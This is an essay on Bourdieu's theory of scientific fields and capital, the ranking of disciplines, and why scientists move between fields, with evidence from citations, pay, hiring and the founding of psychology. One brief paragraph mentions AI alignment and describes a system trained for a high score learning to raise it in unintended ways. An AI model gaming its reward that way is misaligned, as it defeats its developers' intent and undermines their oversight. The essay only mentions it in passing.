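# Prestige hierarchies among disciplines and the conversion of scientific standing from one field to another

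## What are a scientific field and scientific capital?

Scholars, funders and the public tend to treat some academic disciplines as deeper or more scientific than others, and sociologists call this ranking a prestige hierarchy. Scientists who change disciplines take their reputations with them. A physicist who takes up biology brings a doctorate, a reputation and perhaps some prizes, none of which she earned in biology. Biologists may ignore these credentials, or they may listen to her more closely than they would to an unknown scientist with the same ideas.

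The best-known theory of such cases comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002). He described science as a competition for a special kind of credit, scientific capital, and held that some founders of new disciplines had brought capital from a higher-ranked field to a lower-ranked one. In *Field, capital, and habitus*, a review of Bourdieu's influence on the statistical study of publications, Schirone (2023) writes that Bourdieu strongly believed in an established hierarchy of disciplines, with economics well above sociology, the "pariah science". Bourdieu took many of his terms from economics and games, and some of them don't have their everyday meanings.

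### The field

A scientific field, in Bourdieu's sense, is a social space whose members compete for the same kind of recognition under shared rules, rather than a subject matter as in ordinary English. Number theorists form a field because they want the good opinion of other number theorists and can get it only in ways that the others accept. Bourdieu (1975) introduced the idea in *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès* to attack the picture of scientists as a harmonious community, because he thought this picture hid the power some scientists hold over others.

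*The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (Bourdieu, 1991) later gave the fullest short account of a field, describing it as both a distribution of capital and a struggle over it. The structure of the field at any moment is the way capital is distributed, with one laboratory holding a great deal and a new doctoral student hardly any. Over time, people try to gain more capital and to raise the value of the kind they already have. Scientists who have gained a lot under the current order tend to defend it, while those with less to lose have more reason to upset it. Their contests produce the next distribution, so no one's lead is permanently secure.

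The tendency is loose. Bourdieu thought that revolutions in a mature science come mostly from scientists who already have a lot of scientific capital, because it takes years of learning even to see what is wrong with the existing theory.

Small decisions are also part of the struggle. A researcher chooses a problem, a method and a journal, and decides whether to publish a half-checked result quickly or wait until it is solid. Bourdieu read each of these as an investment as well as an intellectual choice. He thought scientists make them using a sense, acquired in training, of where the promising work is, rather than by calculating the returns.

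Bourdieu did not intend this account to debunk science, though it can sound that way. Albert and Kleinman (2011), in *Bringing Pierre Bourdieu to Science and Technology Studies*, contrast him with Robert Merton, the American sociologist who explained scientists' conduct by the norms they share. In Bourdieu's view, scientists offer rational arguments because argument is the legitimate way to beat an opponent in their field. If scientists can win only by answering well-equipped critics, ambitious ones end up producing knowledge that has survived criticism, whatever their motives. He compared the result to a republic whose citizens behave well because it is in their interest.

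### The two components of scientific capital

Scientific capital is the mix of recognised competence and social power that lets a scientist speak with authority on scientific matters. Bourdieu divided it into two kinds. Strictly scientific authority is recognition from competing peers for solving problems they accept as real by methods they accept as sound. Institutional authority, which he called "social authority in matters of science", comes from an organisation, most often a university or another part of the education system, that confers a title, a chair or control over money and posts.

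Bourdieu's own career shows both kinds of authority. Patrick Champagne, a long-time colleague, described it in the preface to Bourdieu's *Les usages sociaux de la science* (1997), the text of a lecture to agricultural researchers. Bourdieu published studies of students in 1964 and of museum visitors in 1966. He founded a laboratory in 1968, entered the Collège de France in 1981, and in the 1990s became the first sociologist to receive the gold medal of the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Any respect other sociologists had for the books was strictly scientific authority. The laboratory and the chair were institutional authority, and he would have kept them even if his colleagues had stopped respecting the books.

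Each component turns into the other. Scientists who solve important problems tend, over time, to receive posts, which give them the means to resist newcomers whose work threatens theirs. An academic title also changes how people judge the work. Bourdieu held that judgments of scientific success are always contaminated by knowledge of the author's place in the social hierarchy, such as their grande école in France or their university in the United States. Those who hold office also tend to present their decisions as purely technical, which makes their office harder to distinguish from their skill. He concluded that the two components can be separated only in thought.

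That conclusion makes the theory hard to test. If a celebrated chemist proposes an idea and everyone adopts it, they may have done so because the idea is good or because the chemist is famous, and the chemist probably became famous by having good ideas. A career history alone can rarely show which explanation is right. Better evidence comes from comparing how people respond to the same work when the name or title on it changes.

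The components also differ in how easily a scientist can lose them. A director whose theory fails, for example, may well remain director. In the 1997 lecture, Bourdieu treated recognition by peers as more exposed to challenge, because new science breaks with assumptions that others still hold. The most inventive researchers therefore sometimes meet violent opposition from their own institutions.

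### Habitus and illusio

Scientists who change fields bring their habitus as well as their credentials. Habitus is Bourdieu's word for trained dispositions, the habits of noticing, judging and acting that people absorb from their upbringing and schooling and then use mostly without reflection. Bourdieu himself trained as a philosopher before he turned to anthropology and sociology, and his training still showed in *La distinction* (1979). The book grew out of a large survey of how French social groups differ, and its subtitle, a social critique of judgement, refers to Kant. As Champagne explains in the preface to Bourdieu's lecture, Bourdieu wanted to know not only who likes what but also the answer to a more philosophical question, which categories organise people's perception of the social world. Someone who changes fields may therefore contribute a way of working that the new field lacked,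 and this is a reason to listen to newcomers whatever their rank.

Illusio, from the Latin for game, is the belief that the game is worth playing. Bourdieu included in it a feel for the game, the ability to tell an important problem from a trivial one, and he thought nobody could have the belief without the feel. The mathematician Andrew Wiles spent some seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Most people would see little reason to work on it, but number theorists understood at once why he had, and the proof made him famous. The example also suggests that a clever outsider may get no credit for solving something difficult if nobody in the new field regards it as a problem.

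### Conversion and autonomy

Conversion here means using capital earned in one field to gain recognition, posts or influence in another. Bourdieu may have done this himself. *Pierre Bourdieu dans l'espace des disciplines* records that in 1992 he described his move from philosophy, "the highest" discipline, to sociology, "the lowest", as a little masochistic. After a short spell as a university lecturer, he was elected a director of research at the École des Hautes Études, where he set up a sociology centre with the approval of Raymond Aron, then a leading figure in French sociology. If his elite training in philosophy helped him get those positions, that was conversion. But he had also published research on Algeria by then, and the list of posts doesn't show whether the electors chose him only for his work as a sociologist.

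The exchange rate of capital from one field is how much recognition a given amount of it obtains in another. Bourdieu pictured players with piles of differently coloured tokens who compete for more tokens and also fight over what each colour is worth. The value of scholars' capital can change even when they stay in the same subject. *How Interdisciplinarity Works*, an essay from the US Social Science Research Council that applies Bourdieu's theory to disciplines, notes that academics who move between countries find that their scientific capital sometimes loses value and sometimes gains it.

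Bourdieu wrote much less about exchange between fields than about competition within them. Schirone cites the sociologist Gil Eyal's argument that field theory is better suited to relations within fields than between them, and connects this gap to Bourdieu's emphasis on how separate fields are. Using the theory to explain migration between disciplines therefore stretches it somewhat.

Bourdieu called this separateness autonomy, the degree to which a field judges work by its own standards rather than those of outsiders. His example of a field with little autonomy is the astronomy of Copernicus, the sixteenth-century cathedral canon who put the Sun at the centre of the planetary system. Astronomy was then still tied to religion and philosophy, and through them to politics. So, in Bourdieu's reading, the Copernicans had to offer a better account of the planets and also claim, under the slogan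 "mathematics for mathematicians", that people with the right competence should settle such questions. Physicists today can overturn a theory without first having to argue about who should judge it.

A field's autonomy makes it harder to convert standing earned elsewhere into standing within it. As a science accumulates theories, instruments and formal methods, a newcomer has to master more of them before she can take part. Eventually hardly anyone outside the field can use or even follow the work, so scientists' only possible audience is their rivals. In the preface to Bourdieu's lecture, Champagne gives the example of advanced mathematics, where one may have no clients except one's worst competitors. These rivals are able to find mistakes and have every incentive to look for them. They also have little use for a reputation made in another field, since people rely on reputation mainly when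 they cannot check the work themselves. A Nobel Prize in chemistry might get a chemist's proof read sooner, but it would not lead mathematicians to accept a proof with a gap in it.

Where a field has little autonomy, scientists can avoid confronting their competitors. Bourdieu described producers who address the public directly and then try to use the standing they gain there in the scientific debate. Others serve governments on expert committees. He also pointed to the American dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water. Health officials considered themselves the only competent party, although many of their opponents were scientists, whom the officials saw as speaking outside their expertise. The audience was laypeople, who could not easily tell whose competence was relevant. Under those conditions, a scientific title from a distant specialty can carry considerable weight.

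Two of Bourdieu's claims are in slight tension. He wrote that in the most autonomous sectors competence as judged by peers is the only effective power, but also that knowledge of rank always contaminates such judgments. The claims are compatible if the first describes a limit that real sciences approach. On that reading, the theory makes the testable prediction that an outsider's credentials should count for less in more autonomous fields.

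### Is any science autonomous?

Hélène Mialet, a scholar of science studies, has objected that no science is autonomous. Laboratories need money from funders with their own purposes, states and firms want particular results, and scientists bring the concerns of the wider society to work. If she is right, the closed circle of expert rivals is an idealisation, and an explanation that depends on it is doubtful. Schirone reports a narrower complaint by the sociologist Michael Burawoy, that Bourdieu overestimated the autonomy of fields and so took the modern university to be more independent of market pressure than it was.

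The reply to Mialet is that autonomy is a matter of degree. The SSRC essay places fields on a scale from independence to a state in which scientists orient their work mainly toward people and ideas outside the field. Bourdieu likewise placed every science somewhere between law and religion at one end and a hypothetical field whose assumptions owed nothing to social convention at the other. He expected autonomy to rise with the amount of specialised knowledge that members must master, and to fall with pressure from outside powers, which is strongest where findings affect how people see their own society. He therefore thought sociology was more exposed to such pressure than physics. A field that takes money from a ministry still counts as a field and has a place on the scale, as mathematics does.

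This answers the blanket objection well enough. It is a weaker reply to Burawoy, who can accept the scale and still hold that Bourdieu misread it. Bourdieu also gave no practical way to measure where a field falls on the scale. He suggested measuring how much social convention a field's assumptions contain, but it is hard to see how anyone would do that. Rougher indicators include who decides on hiring and funding, and whether popularity with the public raises a scientist's standing among colleagues. Other critics have complained more generally about the lack of evidence. *Bourdieu's Rationalist Science of Science* (2011) describes his framework as mostly a priori reasoning about scientists competing for capital. *Bourdieu's Cleft Sociology of Science* (2011) finds two different approaches in his writings and considers the one in his empirical studies more broadly valuable than the better-known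 one in his theoretical essays. The definitions of field and capital come largely from his theoretical work, so it seems wise to treat the claims he built on them as hypotheses.

People have applied such questions about outside credentials to AI alignment, a young field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. For example, a system trained to earn a high score may learn to raise the score in a way nobody wanted, and alignment researchers look for ways to prevent or at least detect this.

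## Are the disciplines ranked, and by what measure?

Bourdieu's remark about the founders of new disciplines reflects a more general claim, the status-gradient thesis, that scientists who change fields tend to move from higher-ranked fields to lower-ranked ones and turn their old credentials into authority there. The thesis makes sense only if fields have ranks, which Bourdieu mostly took for granted.

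People may rank disciplines by how much the experts in them agree with each other, how highly other academics regard them, how highly the public regards them, or how well they pay. A discipline can rank high on one of these measures and low on another, so evidence about one doesn't settle the rest.

### Agreement among experts

The classic order of the sciences comes from the French philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857). He put astronomy first, then physics and chemistry, then biology, and finally the study of society, which he later named sociology. As Fanelli (2010) explains in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Comte thought the later sciences had more complex subjects, less precise knowledge and a shorter history of progress. But he considered sociology, the least developed science, to be the queen of the sciences and the goal of all research, so he didn't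 mean the order as a ranking by merit.

Later writers kept the order but called the sciences "hard" and "soft". The usual idea is that data and theory settle most questions in a hard science, while reputation, politics and taste have more influence in a soft one. The sociologist Norman Storer instead defined hardness by how much mathematics a field uses, according to the encyclopedia article *Hard and soft science*.

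The American sociologist Stephen Cole doubted that physicists agree with each other more than social scientists do, as they should if data and theory settle more in physics. *The Hierarchy of the sciences?* (Cole, 1983) brought together seven years of his comparisons between the natural and social sciences, including evidence from grant reviewing. He and his colleagues took 150 proposals submitted to the US National Science Foundation, 50 each in chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics. The foundation had funded half of them. New reviewers judged all 150, and the physicists agreed with one another no more than the economists did. In a later comment, *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, Cole held that consensus is low at the research frontier of every discipline, and not significantly lower in the social sciences.

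Cole did find that social science textbooks relied more on recent work, while the contents of natural science textbooks stayed more constant. This fits a distinction between a discipline's core, the accepted knowledge that students learn, and its frontier, where researchers produce new claims, most of which won't last. Physics students all learn the same mechanics, which nobody disputes, but their professors may disagree about which new experiment deserves money as much as sociologists disagree about which new survey does.

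Grant reviewing is a fairly narrow test of agreement, because reviewers judge which work looks promising, and they can disagree about that while agreeing on what would count as a good result. Fifty proposals per field is also a small sample, so the study could have missed a modest difference between physics and economics.

Fanelli tried to measure the frontier another way. Scientists generally like to see their hypotheses confirmed, and loose theories and methods give them more room to find what they expect. If the social sciences are softer, more of their papers should report support for their hypotheses. Fanelli searched 10,837 journals for papers that reported testing a hypothesis and recorded whether they found full or partial support for it. The final sample had 2,434 papers in 20 disciplines, and 84% of them reported support. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in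 psychology and psychiatry.

Across the broad groups of disciplines, the odds of a positive result were about 2.3 times higher in the social sciences than in the physical sciences, with biology in between. That figure allows for differences between pure and applied disciplines and for papers that tested several hypotheses. It matches Comte's order, but the match is loose:

- Physics and chemistry had higher raw shares of positive results than the general social sciences category, though adjusting for papers with several hypotheses reversed this.
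- Applied disciplines showed no trend at all.
- Fanelli's statistical models accounted for only about 5% of the variation between papers at best.
- Mathematics was missing, because the search found no mathematical papers that tested a hypothesis.

Fanelli also classified the papers himself, knowing each one's discipline, so he could have introduced the bias he was measuring. An assistant with brief written instructions agreed with him on 18 of 20 papers, which is somewhat reassuring. A harder problem is that a high success rate can have explanations other than bias. For example, social scientists may do more informal observation before they commit to a hypothesis, and so test more hypotheses that are true.

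Broader measures give similar results. *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli and Glänzel, 2013) used nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines to test whether the sciences form a gradual order, two distinct groups, or neither. On most of its indicators of consensus, biology again came out between the physical and social sciences, which supports a gradual order. McFarland and co-authors compared the language of published articles in eight disciplines, looking for signs of consensus and rapid discovery. They found consistent differences between the hard and soft sciences, but some disciplines within each group did not rank where expected.

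Cole and Fanelli could both be right, because reviewers' agreement about proposals and bias in published results are different things. Disciplines do seem to fall into a rough order by how tightly evidence constrains researchers, but neighbouring disciplines overlap so much that ranking them would be rash.

### Esteem among academics

Fanelli describes an earlier survey in which 222 scholars rated how similar various disciplines were. Their answers separated hard fields from soft ones, pure from applied, and the study of living things from the rest. But these ratings don't show that the scholars ranked the disciplines, since someone can think physics and sociology are very different without thinking that either is better.

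*Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines* (2015), a study of gender gaps by Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues, comes closer to measuring esteem. They asked 1,820 academics in 30 disciplines at American universities how far success in their own field depends on a talent that can't be taught. Mathematicians and philosophers put the most weight on such talent, and people in education and psychology put much less. Fields whose members stressed brilliance more tended to award a smaller share of their new doctorates to women, with a correlation of about −0.6.

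Ginther and Kahn disputed this explanation in their *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*. They added each field's scores on the Graduate Record Examination, the usual American test for graduate admission, to the analysis. They concluded that the share of women followed a field's mathematical content and that beliefs about innate ability were irrelevant. Cimpian and Leslie objected in their *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions”* that the variables overlapped far too much to separate their effects. When they avoided this overlap, beliefs about brilliance again predicted the gender gaps.

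This argument is about why some fields have few women, and its outcome wouldn't change which fields prize brilliance. Philosophy, which Bourdieu had called the highest discipline, ranks at the top with mathematics in how much it prizes brilliance, although it is nowhere near the hard end of the sciences. But the survey is a weak measure of esteem because philosophers were describing their own field. Their answers don't show whether historians or biologists think more of someone for having a philosophy degree.

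Citations give some evidence of how disciplines treat each other. In *The Superiority of Economists*, Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2015) counted how often articles in the leading American economics, political science and sociology journals cited the top 25 journals of each discipline from 2000 to 2009.

| Citing journal | References to economics | References to political science | References to sociology |
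|---|---|---|---|
| *American Economic Review* | 40.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| *American Political Science Review* | 4.1% | 17.5% | 1.0% |
| *American Sociological Review* | 2.3% | 2.0% | 22% |

Sociologists gave economics more than seven times the share of references that economists gave sociology, and political scientists gave economics about five times the share they received from it. Sociologists also cited political science twice as heavily as political scientists cited sociology. If disciplines mostly cite those ranked above them, the order is economics, political science, sociology. Citations of individual authors fit this order. Bourdieu was the most cited name in American sociology, but the economics journal mentioned him only once in the decade, while the sociology journal cited the economist Gary Becker 41 times.

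A citation doesn't always show esteem, though, since sociologists often cite economists to criticise them. Fourcade and colleagues mention that outsiders may also find economics easier to cite because economists share a more unified set of ideas. The percentages aren't adjusted for the number of articles each discipline publishes, and they omit books, which matter more in sociology and political science. These problems could explain part of the sevenfold gap, but I would be surprised if they explained all of it.

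Economists think highly of their own discipline. Fourcade and colleagues cite a survey from the early 2000s in which 77% of graduate students in elite economics programmes agreed that economics was the most scientific of the social sciences. In a 2006 survey, 57% of economics professors disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline, compared with 25% of sociologists and 9% of psychologists. Only about 44 economists answered, so the 57% is imprecise, but the gap is wide. On panels that award fellowships across disciplines, economists were also more confident than other panellists in judging excellence, even outside their own subject.

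The steepness of a discipline's internal hierarchy is separate from its standing among disciplines, though the two can be confused. Freeman, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *High and Rising Institutional Concentration of Award-Winning Economists*, traced the careers of 5,782 prize winners in 18 fields. Economics was the most concentrated, with eight institutions accounting for half of its winners' academic time, compared with 26 in physics. This is good evidence that economists care a lot about which university someone comes from, but it gives no reason to rank economics above physics.

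### Public esteem and pay

The evidence on public esteem is thinner. Laypeople, like academics, think some fields demand more brilliance than others. In experiments, people also tend to favour explanations that contain mathematics or refer to a more basic science. Physics and mathematics probably benefit from this.

Economists have considerable influence over governments, but the public does not always agree with them. Most economists believe that protecting domestic industry from imports does harm, while the average American thinks that buying American helps the economy. Economists generally prefer a carbon tax to emissions standards for cars, and most Americans disagree. These disagreements are little evidence of the discipline's rank, because people can reject economists' advice on imports and still think economics more impressive than sociology. They are, however, a reason not to infer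 public esteem from official influence.

Pay is much easier to measure than prestige. Fourcade and colleagues report that in 2012 the average economics teacher in American higher education earned $103,000 and the average sociology teacher $76,000. The best-paid tenth earned at least $160,000 in economics and $118,000 in sociology. These figures exclude consulting income. Economists also earned more than physicists and mathematicians, and only computer scientists and engineers earned more than economists.

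Much of the difference in pay between disciplines probably reflects demand from employers outside the discipline. In 2004 the top 20 American business schools employed 549 faculty with economics doctorates, nearly as many as the 637 in the top 20 economics departments. A university that wants to keep an economist has to compete with those schools, and with banks and consultancies. It faces less competition for a philosopher. Salaries therefore reflect what a skill is worth to employers, which may have little to do with what other scholars think of it.

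### Hiring between disciplines

Hiring might seem a better guide to rank, since a department that appoints an outsider commits itself for decades. Within a discipline, hiring follows prestige. Fourcade and colleagues cite a comparison of seven disciplines in which universities hired only from institutions of similar or higher rank. If disciplines were ranked the same way, higher-ranked ones would place graduates in lower-ranked ones and hire few of theirs.

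Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring* has the largest dataset on hiring between fields. It covers 107,039 tenure-track faculty employed in the United States between 2011 and 2023. Across 116 fields, about 37% of them worked in a field other than that of their doctorate. Movement mostly ran both ways, as fields that sent many graduates elsewhere also tended to hire many outsiders (a correlation of 0.88). Physics and astronomy, for example, each train a sizeable part of the other's faculty.

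Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore compared the topics of these people's publications before and after the appointment and found that 77.5% had stayed with the same kind of research. Some had already been working on the hiring field's topics, and others continued with their old field's topics in the new department.

Some flows between fields do run mainly one way. Economists get jobs in finance, management and public policy, but economics departments hire few people from those fields. Psychologists similarly move into special education and neuroscience. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore suggest that such fields share a body of theory, and that academics can therefore order them by how fundamental they are. That may be right, but business schools also need more teachers than they train, and they pay well.

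Ranking disciplines by their balance of hiring gives odd results, implausibly placing comparative literature above economics, chemistry, physics and mathematics. For every 100 of its own faculty, economics sends out 39 more people than it takes in. The surplus is 26 in chemistry and 12 in physics, while mathematics has a deficit of 10. Comparative literature has a surplus of 130 because it has very few posts of its own and most of its graduates teach in other departments.

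### Which ranking matters for the thesis?

Where economics ranks depends heavily on the measure. In Fanelli's data, the odds of a positive result were about five times as high for papers in economics and business as for papers in space science, which puts economics at the soft end beside psychology. But Cole's grant reviewers agreed about economics roughly as much as about physics. Economics leads the social sciences in citations, and in pay it is also ahead of physics and mathematics.

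Suppose a mathematician takes a post in an economics department. In Comte's order, which places mathematics before even astronomy, she has moved down, as we would expect from the status-gradient thesis. But her salary has probably gone up, so if rank is measured by pay, her move counts against the thesis.

The relevant measure is esteem among academics, particularly those in the field the newcomer enters. When a mathematician moves into economics, economists decide whether to publish her papers and support her promotion, so their respect for mathematical training matters. This measure doesn't require a single ranking of all disciplines. Economists might think highly of mathematicians while historians do not, in which case the same doctorate would earn her more standing in an economics department than in a history department.

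The other rankings can still have indirect effects. Outsiders may respect a field partly because its experts agree with one another. Public esteem matters more in fields with little autonomy, where ministers, donors or journalists help decide who is listened to. Higher pay gives people a reason to change fields, sometimes to one their old colleagues look down on.

Academic esteem is also the ranking with the least direct evidence. Leslie and colleagues asked people about their own fields, and Fourcade and colleagues mostly counted citations. A better study would ask economists, biologists and sociologists how they regard a doctorate from each of the other disciplines, preferably before looking at who moves where. Inferring the ranks from the moves would make the thesis true by definition, because the field people left would always count as the higher one.

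## Why would a scientist move to a lower-ranked field?

A physicist who takes up psychology has to learn new methods and may lose touch with her old colleagues. If academics think less of psychology than of physics, she also risks some of her standing. Several founders of disciplines nevertheless made such moves. Bourdieu explained why in a few sentences of his 1991 essay, the source of the status-gradient thesis.

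### Bourdieu's argument

Bourdieu was writing about revolutions that create a new field, rather than ones that replace a theory within an existing field. His examples were Gustav Fechner, Sigmund Freud and Émile Durkheim. Fechner was professor of physics at Leipzig before he founded psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Freud did laboratory research on the nervous system before he developed psychoanalysis, and Durkheim trained as a philosopher before he made sociology a university subject in France.

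Bourdieu held that such founders had nearly always accumulated a great deal of capital, and that these three had done so in a higher-ranked field than the one they entered. Much of this capital was technical, so a founder brought methods that people already working on the subject didn't have. Like a physicist, Fechner could treat the strength of a sensation as a quantity and look for the equation that linked it to the size of a weight or the brightness of a light.

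Many scientists have skills that would be useful in a lower-ranked field, but few of them move. Bourdieu thought the founders differed in their social origins. They came from a class, ethnic group or religion that was rare at their level of science, so they ranked high by achievement but low by birth. Freud was a Jew in Vienna, and Durkheim was the son of a rabbi. Bourdieu thought people in this ambivalent position were more likely to think and act unconventionally.

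The founders' origins also mattered because of what Bourdieu called the fear of derogation. Under the French monarchy, a nobleman who went into trade could lose his noble rank, a penalty known in law as *dérogeance*. A scientist who regards high standing as his due has a similar reason to avoid a field his colleagues look down on. The founders didn't feel entitled to high standing, so the fear didn't hold them back. Bourdieu wrote only that it affected "others", without estimating how many high-ranking scientists it deters from moving.

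The founders also kept the ambitions of the field they had left. A physicist who enters psychology with those ambitions wants to find laws, and the approval of the few people already working on the subject won't satisfy him. He can recover his old standing only if academics come to respect the new discipline, so he tries to raise its status out of self-interest.

Three careers are weak support for "nearly always". Bourdieu chose founders who succeeded, which leaves out any distinguished scientists who entered low-ranked fields and failed to raise their standing. Fechner also fits the account badly. He was the son of a Lutheran pastor, a common background among German professors, and he had given up his physics chair because of illness some twenty years before he published his main work on psychophysics in 1860.

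Social origin could also make a scientist less likely to move. In the same essay, Bourdieu mentions "oblates", scholars devoted to the academic system who prefer safe work and a predictable career. The word originally meant children whose parents gave them to a monastery. Someone from a poor family who owes their career to school might well become an oblate rather than a rebel, so an unusual background is a poor predictor of who will move.

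Founders are a tiny minority of the scientists who change fields, so the claim that those who change fields tend to move to lower-ranked ones needs separate evidence. The American hiring data count somewhat against it, since people moved in both directions between most fields.

### Did physiology outrank philosophy?

As historical support, Bourdieu cited *Social factors in the origins of a new science* (1966), a study by Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins of how psychology was founded. Their main case was Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist who took a chair of philosophy and in 1879 founded the first continuously operating psychological laboratory, at Leipzig. They argued that physiology then had higher standing but few vacant chairs, while philosophy had more openings. By moving, Wundt could get a chair but would lose standing. He avoided the loss by applying physiologists' experimental methods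 to philosophers' questions about the mind, and so created a new role, the experimental psychologist. Ben-David and Collins called this "role hybridization" and thought it began psychology's sustained growth as a discipline.

In their account, Wundt moved because he lacked a chair. This explanation does not require him to be a social outsider, and he was in fact another pastor's son, so he does not quite fit Bourdieu's picture of a founder.

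The explanation requires physiology to have outranked philosophy. One piece of evidence for this comes from Ash (1980), in *Academic Politics in the History of Science*. A new journal for psychology and the physiology of the sense organs appeared in 1890, and its masthead listed four physiologists and one famous former physiologist, Hermann von Helmholtz. The psychologists evidently thought these names worth having. But they would have wanted physiologists anyway, because the journal covered the sense organs.

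Other facts are harder to reconcile with the claim. Experimental psychology grew up inside German philosophy departments, and Kusch describes in *Psychologism* (1995) how "pure" philosophers fought the experimenters for academic status and institutional power. In 1913 philosophers petitioned against giving any more philosophy chairs to experimental psychologists. Wundt, philosophy's most famous recruit from physiology, opposed separating the two subjects, which is a bit odd if philosophy was a step down from physiology. He may have cared more about the chairs than about status.

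In 1979 Kurt Danziger criticised Ben-David and Collins and described other factors in Wundt's decision to change fields. Ash calls the critique telling. Curiosity is a plausible motive. According to the encyclopedia article *Wundt, Wilhelm*, he had already written of an experimental psychology between philosophy and physiology while still a physiologist, and he turned to philosophy gradually. He published a physiology textbook in 1864 and a handbook of medical physics in 1867. He therefore had the idea of a hybrid science well before he had a philosophy chair, whereas Ben-David and Collins explained the hybrid as his solution to a problem the chair created.

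Ash cites the historian Dorothy Ross's 1967 comment on their article, along with contemporary evidence of specialisation in philosophy. If philosophy was already dividing into specialties, experimental psychology could have arisen as one of them without Wundt needing to escape a gap in rank.

Ash also very much doubts that the explanation applies to anyone but Wundt. The other leading figures in Kusch's account of the new psychology are Franz Brentano, Carl Stumpf, Hermann Ebbinghaus, Georg Elias Müller and Oswald Külpe. They had come up through philosophy or, in Külpe's case, through Wundt's laboratory, so they had no standing in physiology to protect.

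Ben-David returned to the subject in *The Scientist's Role in Society* (1971), writing that the German psychologists wanted to revolutionise philosophy as an academic discipline. Ash objects that Ben-David gave no evidence that they intended this. A better defence would be that Wundt cared about the opinion of other laboratory scientists, who could look down on philosophy even while ministries and the educated public honoured it. To check this, a historian would need evidence of what physiologists of the 1860s and 1870s thought of philosophers, which the number of vacant chairs doesn't provide.

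If Wundt hoped to raise psychology's standing in German universities, he had limited success. Ash reports that of the 17 assistants Wundt had had by 1909, five ended up teaching at Leipzig and four abroad, while only three obtained permanent posts at other German-speaking universities. Ben-David and Collins's list looks slightly better. Of the 13 scholars who wrote their second thesis, the qualification for university teaching, with Wundt, six found positions elsewhere in Germany.

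Philosophy also has opposite ranks in the two best-known cases, since Durkheim's philosophical training counts as capital from a superior field while Wundt's philosophy chair counts as a step down. Both descriptions could be right, because French and German academics may have ranked philosophy differently. But anyone who uses the thesis then has to establish the ranking for each country and period.

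### Who has most reason to move?

Sociologists of science disagree about which scientists are likely to enter new fields. Some expect scientists in weak positions to move. Braun (2012), in *Why do Scientists Migrate?*, reads Bourdieu's 1975 article as saying that newcomers and people low in the hierarchy look for topics with fewer competitors because they have poor chances against established rivals. Daryl Chubin argued similarly in 1976 that marginal scientists, who have weak ties to their colleagues, are less attached to the establishment's views.

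When Bourdieu wrote about Fechner, Freud and Durkheim, he instead expected scientists who changed fields to have a lot of scientific capital but be socially marginal. Both views could be right, since many weak scientists might enter new topics while only a few strong ones manage to found disciplines.

According to Braun's summary, Scott Frickel and Neil Gross argued in 2005 that established scientists have a freedom others lack, because colleagues expect them to present weird ideas and can no longer do much to punish them. Frickel and Gross were writing about movements that protest against accepted views. They added that scientists join these movements partly because they are dissatisfied with existing knowledge, and that the movements need money and jobs to succeed.

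If scientists in weak positions are the ones who move, a tenured prizewinner should be among the last to change fields. Frickel and Gross would expect her to be among the first, and Bourdieu would expect it to depend on her family background.

### Braun's model of the choice

Braun tried to combine these motives in one model, in which a scientist compares what she expects from a new field with what she expects if she stays. The payoff from either field is

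U = wR + (1 − w)RES

where R is the reputation she expects there and RES is the resources she expects, above all a secure job. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about reputation. A scientist with w = 1 cares about nothing else, and one with w = 0 cares only about resources.

Braun gives no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a scientist expects reputation R = 60 and resources RES = 70 if she stays. In the new field she expects R = 90, because she would have few rivals, but only RES = 40, because it has hardly any posts. If she gives reputation a weight of w and resources a weight of 1 − w, staying is worth 70 − 10w and moving is worth 40 + 50w. The two are equal at w = 0.5, so she moves only if she cares more about reputation than about resources.

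Now suppose she is a tenured star who can take her job and laboratory with her, so RES stays at 70. Moving is then worth 70 + 20w, which is more than staying is worth whenever w is positive.

| Weight on reputation (w) | Stay | Move without a secure job | Move with tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68 | 50 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 65 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 80 | 86 |

Job security removes the usual penalty for moving, so even a slight interest in fame gives the star a reason to go. A low rank for the new field can reverse this. Braun has no separate term for rank, but R can include it. If the star expects colleagues to discount her work in the new field, so that R there is 50 instead of 90, moving is worth 70 − 20w and she stays at any positive w. This is a simple version of the fear of derogation that Bourdieu described.

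The full model has three more ingredients. Effectiveness is how well a field's theories and methods answer the questions the scientist cares about, and it multiplies the payoff. Braun writes it as m for the old field and n for the new one, each between 0 and 1. C is the cost of moving, which includes learning new methods, losing contacts and buying equipment. The probability that the new field will establish itself is p. A scientist moves if

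pnU(new) + (1 − p)mU(old) − C > mU(old)

Subtracting mU(old) from both sides and dividing by p gives

nU(new) − mU(old) > C/p

Moving is therefore worthwhile only if the gain exceeds C/p, the cost divided by the chance of success. In the same illustration, let w = 0.7, m = n = 0.8 and C = 4. The scientist without tenure gains 0.8 × (75 − 63) = 9.6 by moving, and the star gains 0.8 × (84 − 63) = 16.8. Both move if the new field has an even chance of establishing itself, since C/p is then 8, but only the star moves if the chance is one in four, which raises C/p to 16.

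The formula assumes that a scientist whose new field comes to nothing still receives the full payoff of her old field, minus the cost of moving. That is reasonable for a tenured professor but too generous for a postdoctoral researcher, who may have no job to go back to after five years on a failed field. In a more realistic version, weak scientists would have even less reason to move.

Braun also lets the values change as a field ages, so different people have reason to enter it at different times. At first the field offers a lot of reputation to win but few jobs. He expects the earliest arrivals to be senior scientists with secure posts, who want to make a discovery and can keep their old contacts. Junior scientists follow, often as students of a founder, because they have little invested in their old fields. Later entrants care more about the grants and posts that the field can offer by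 then.

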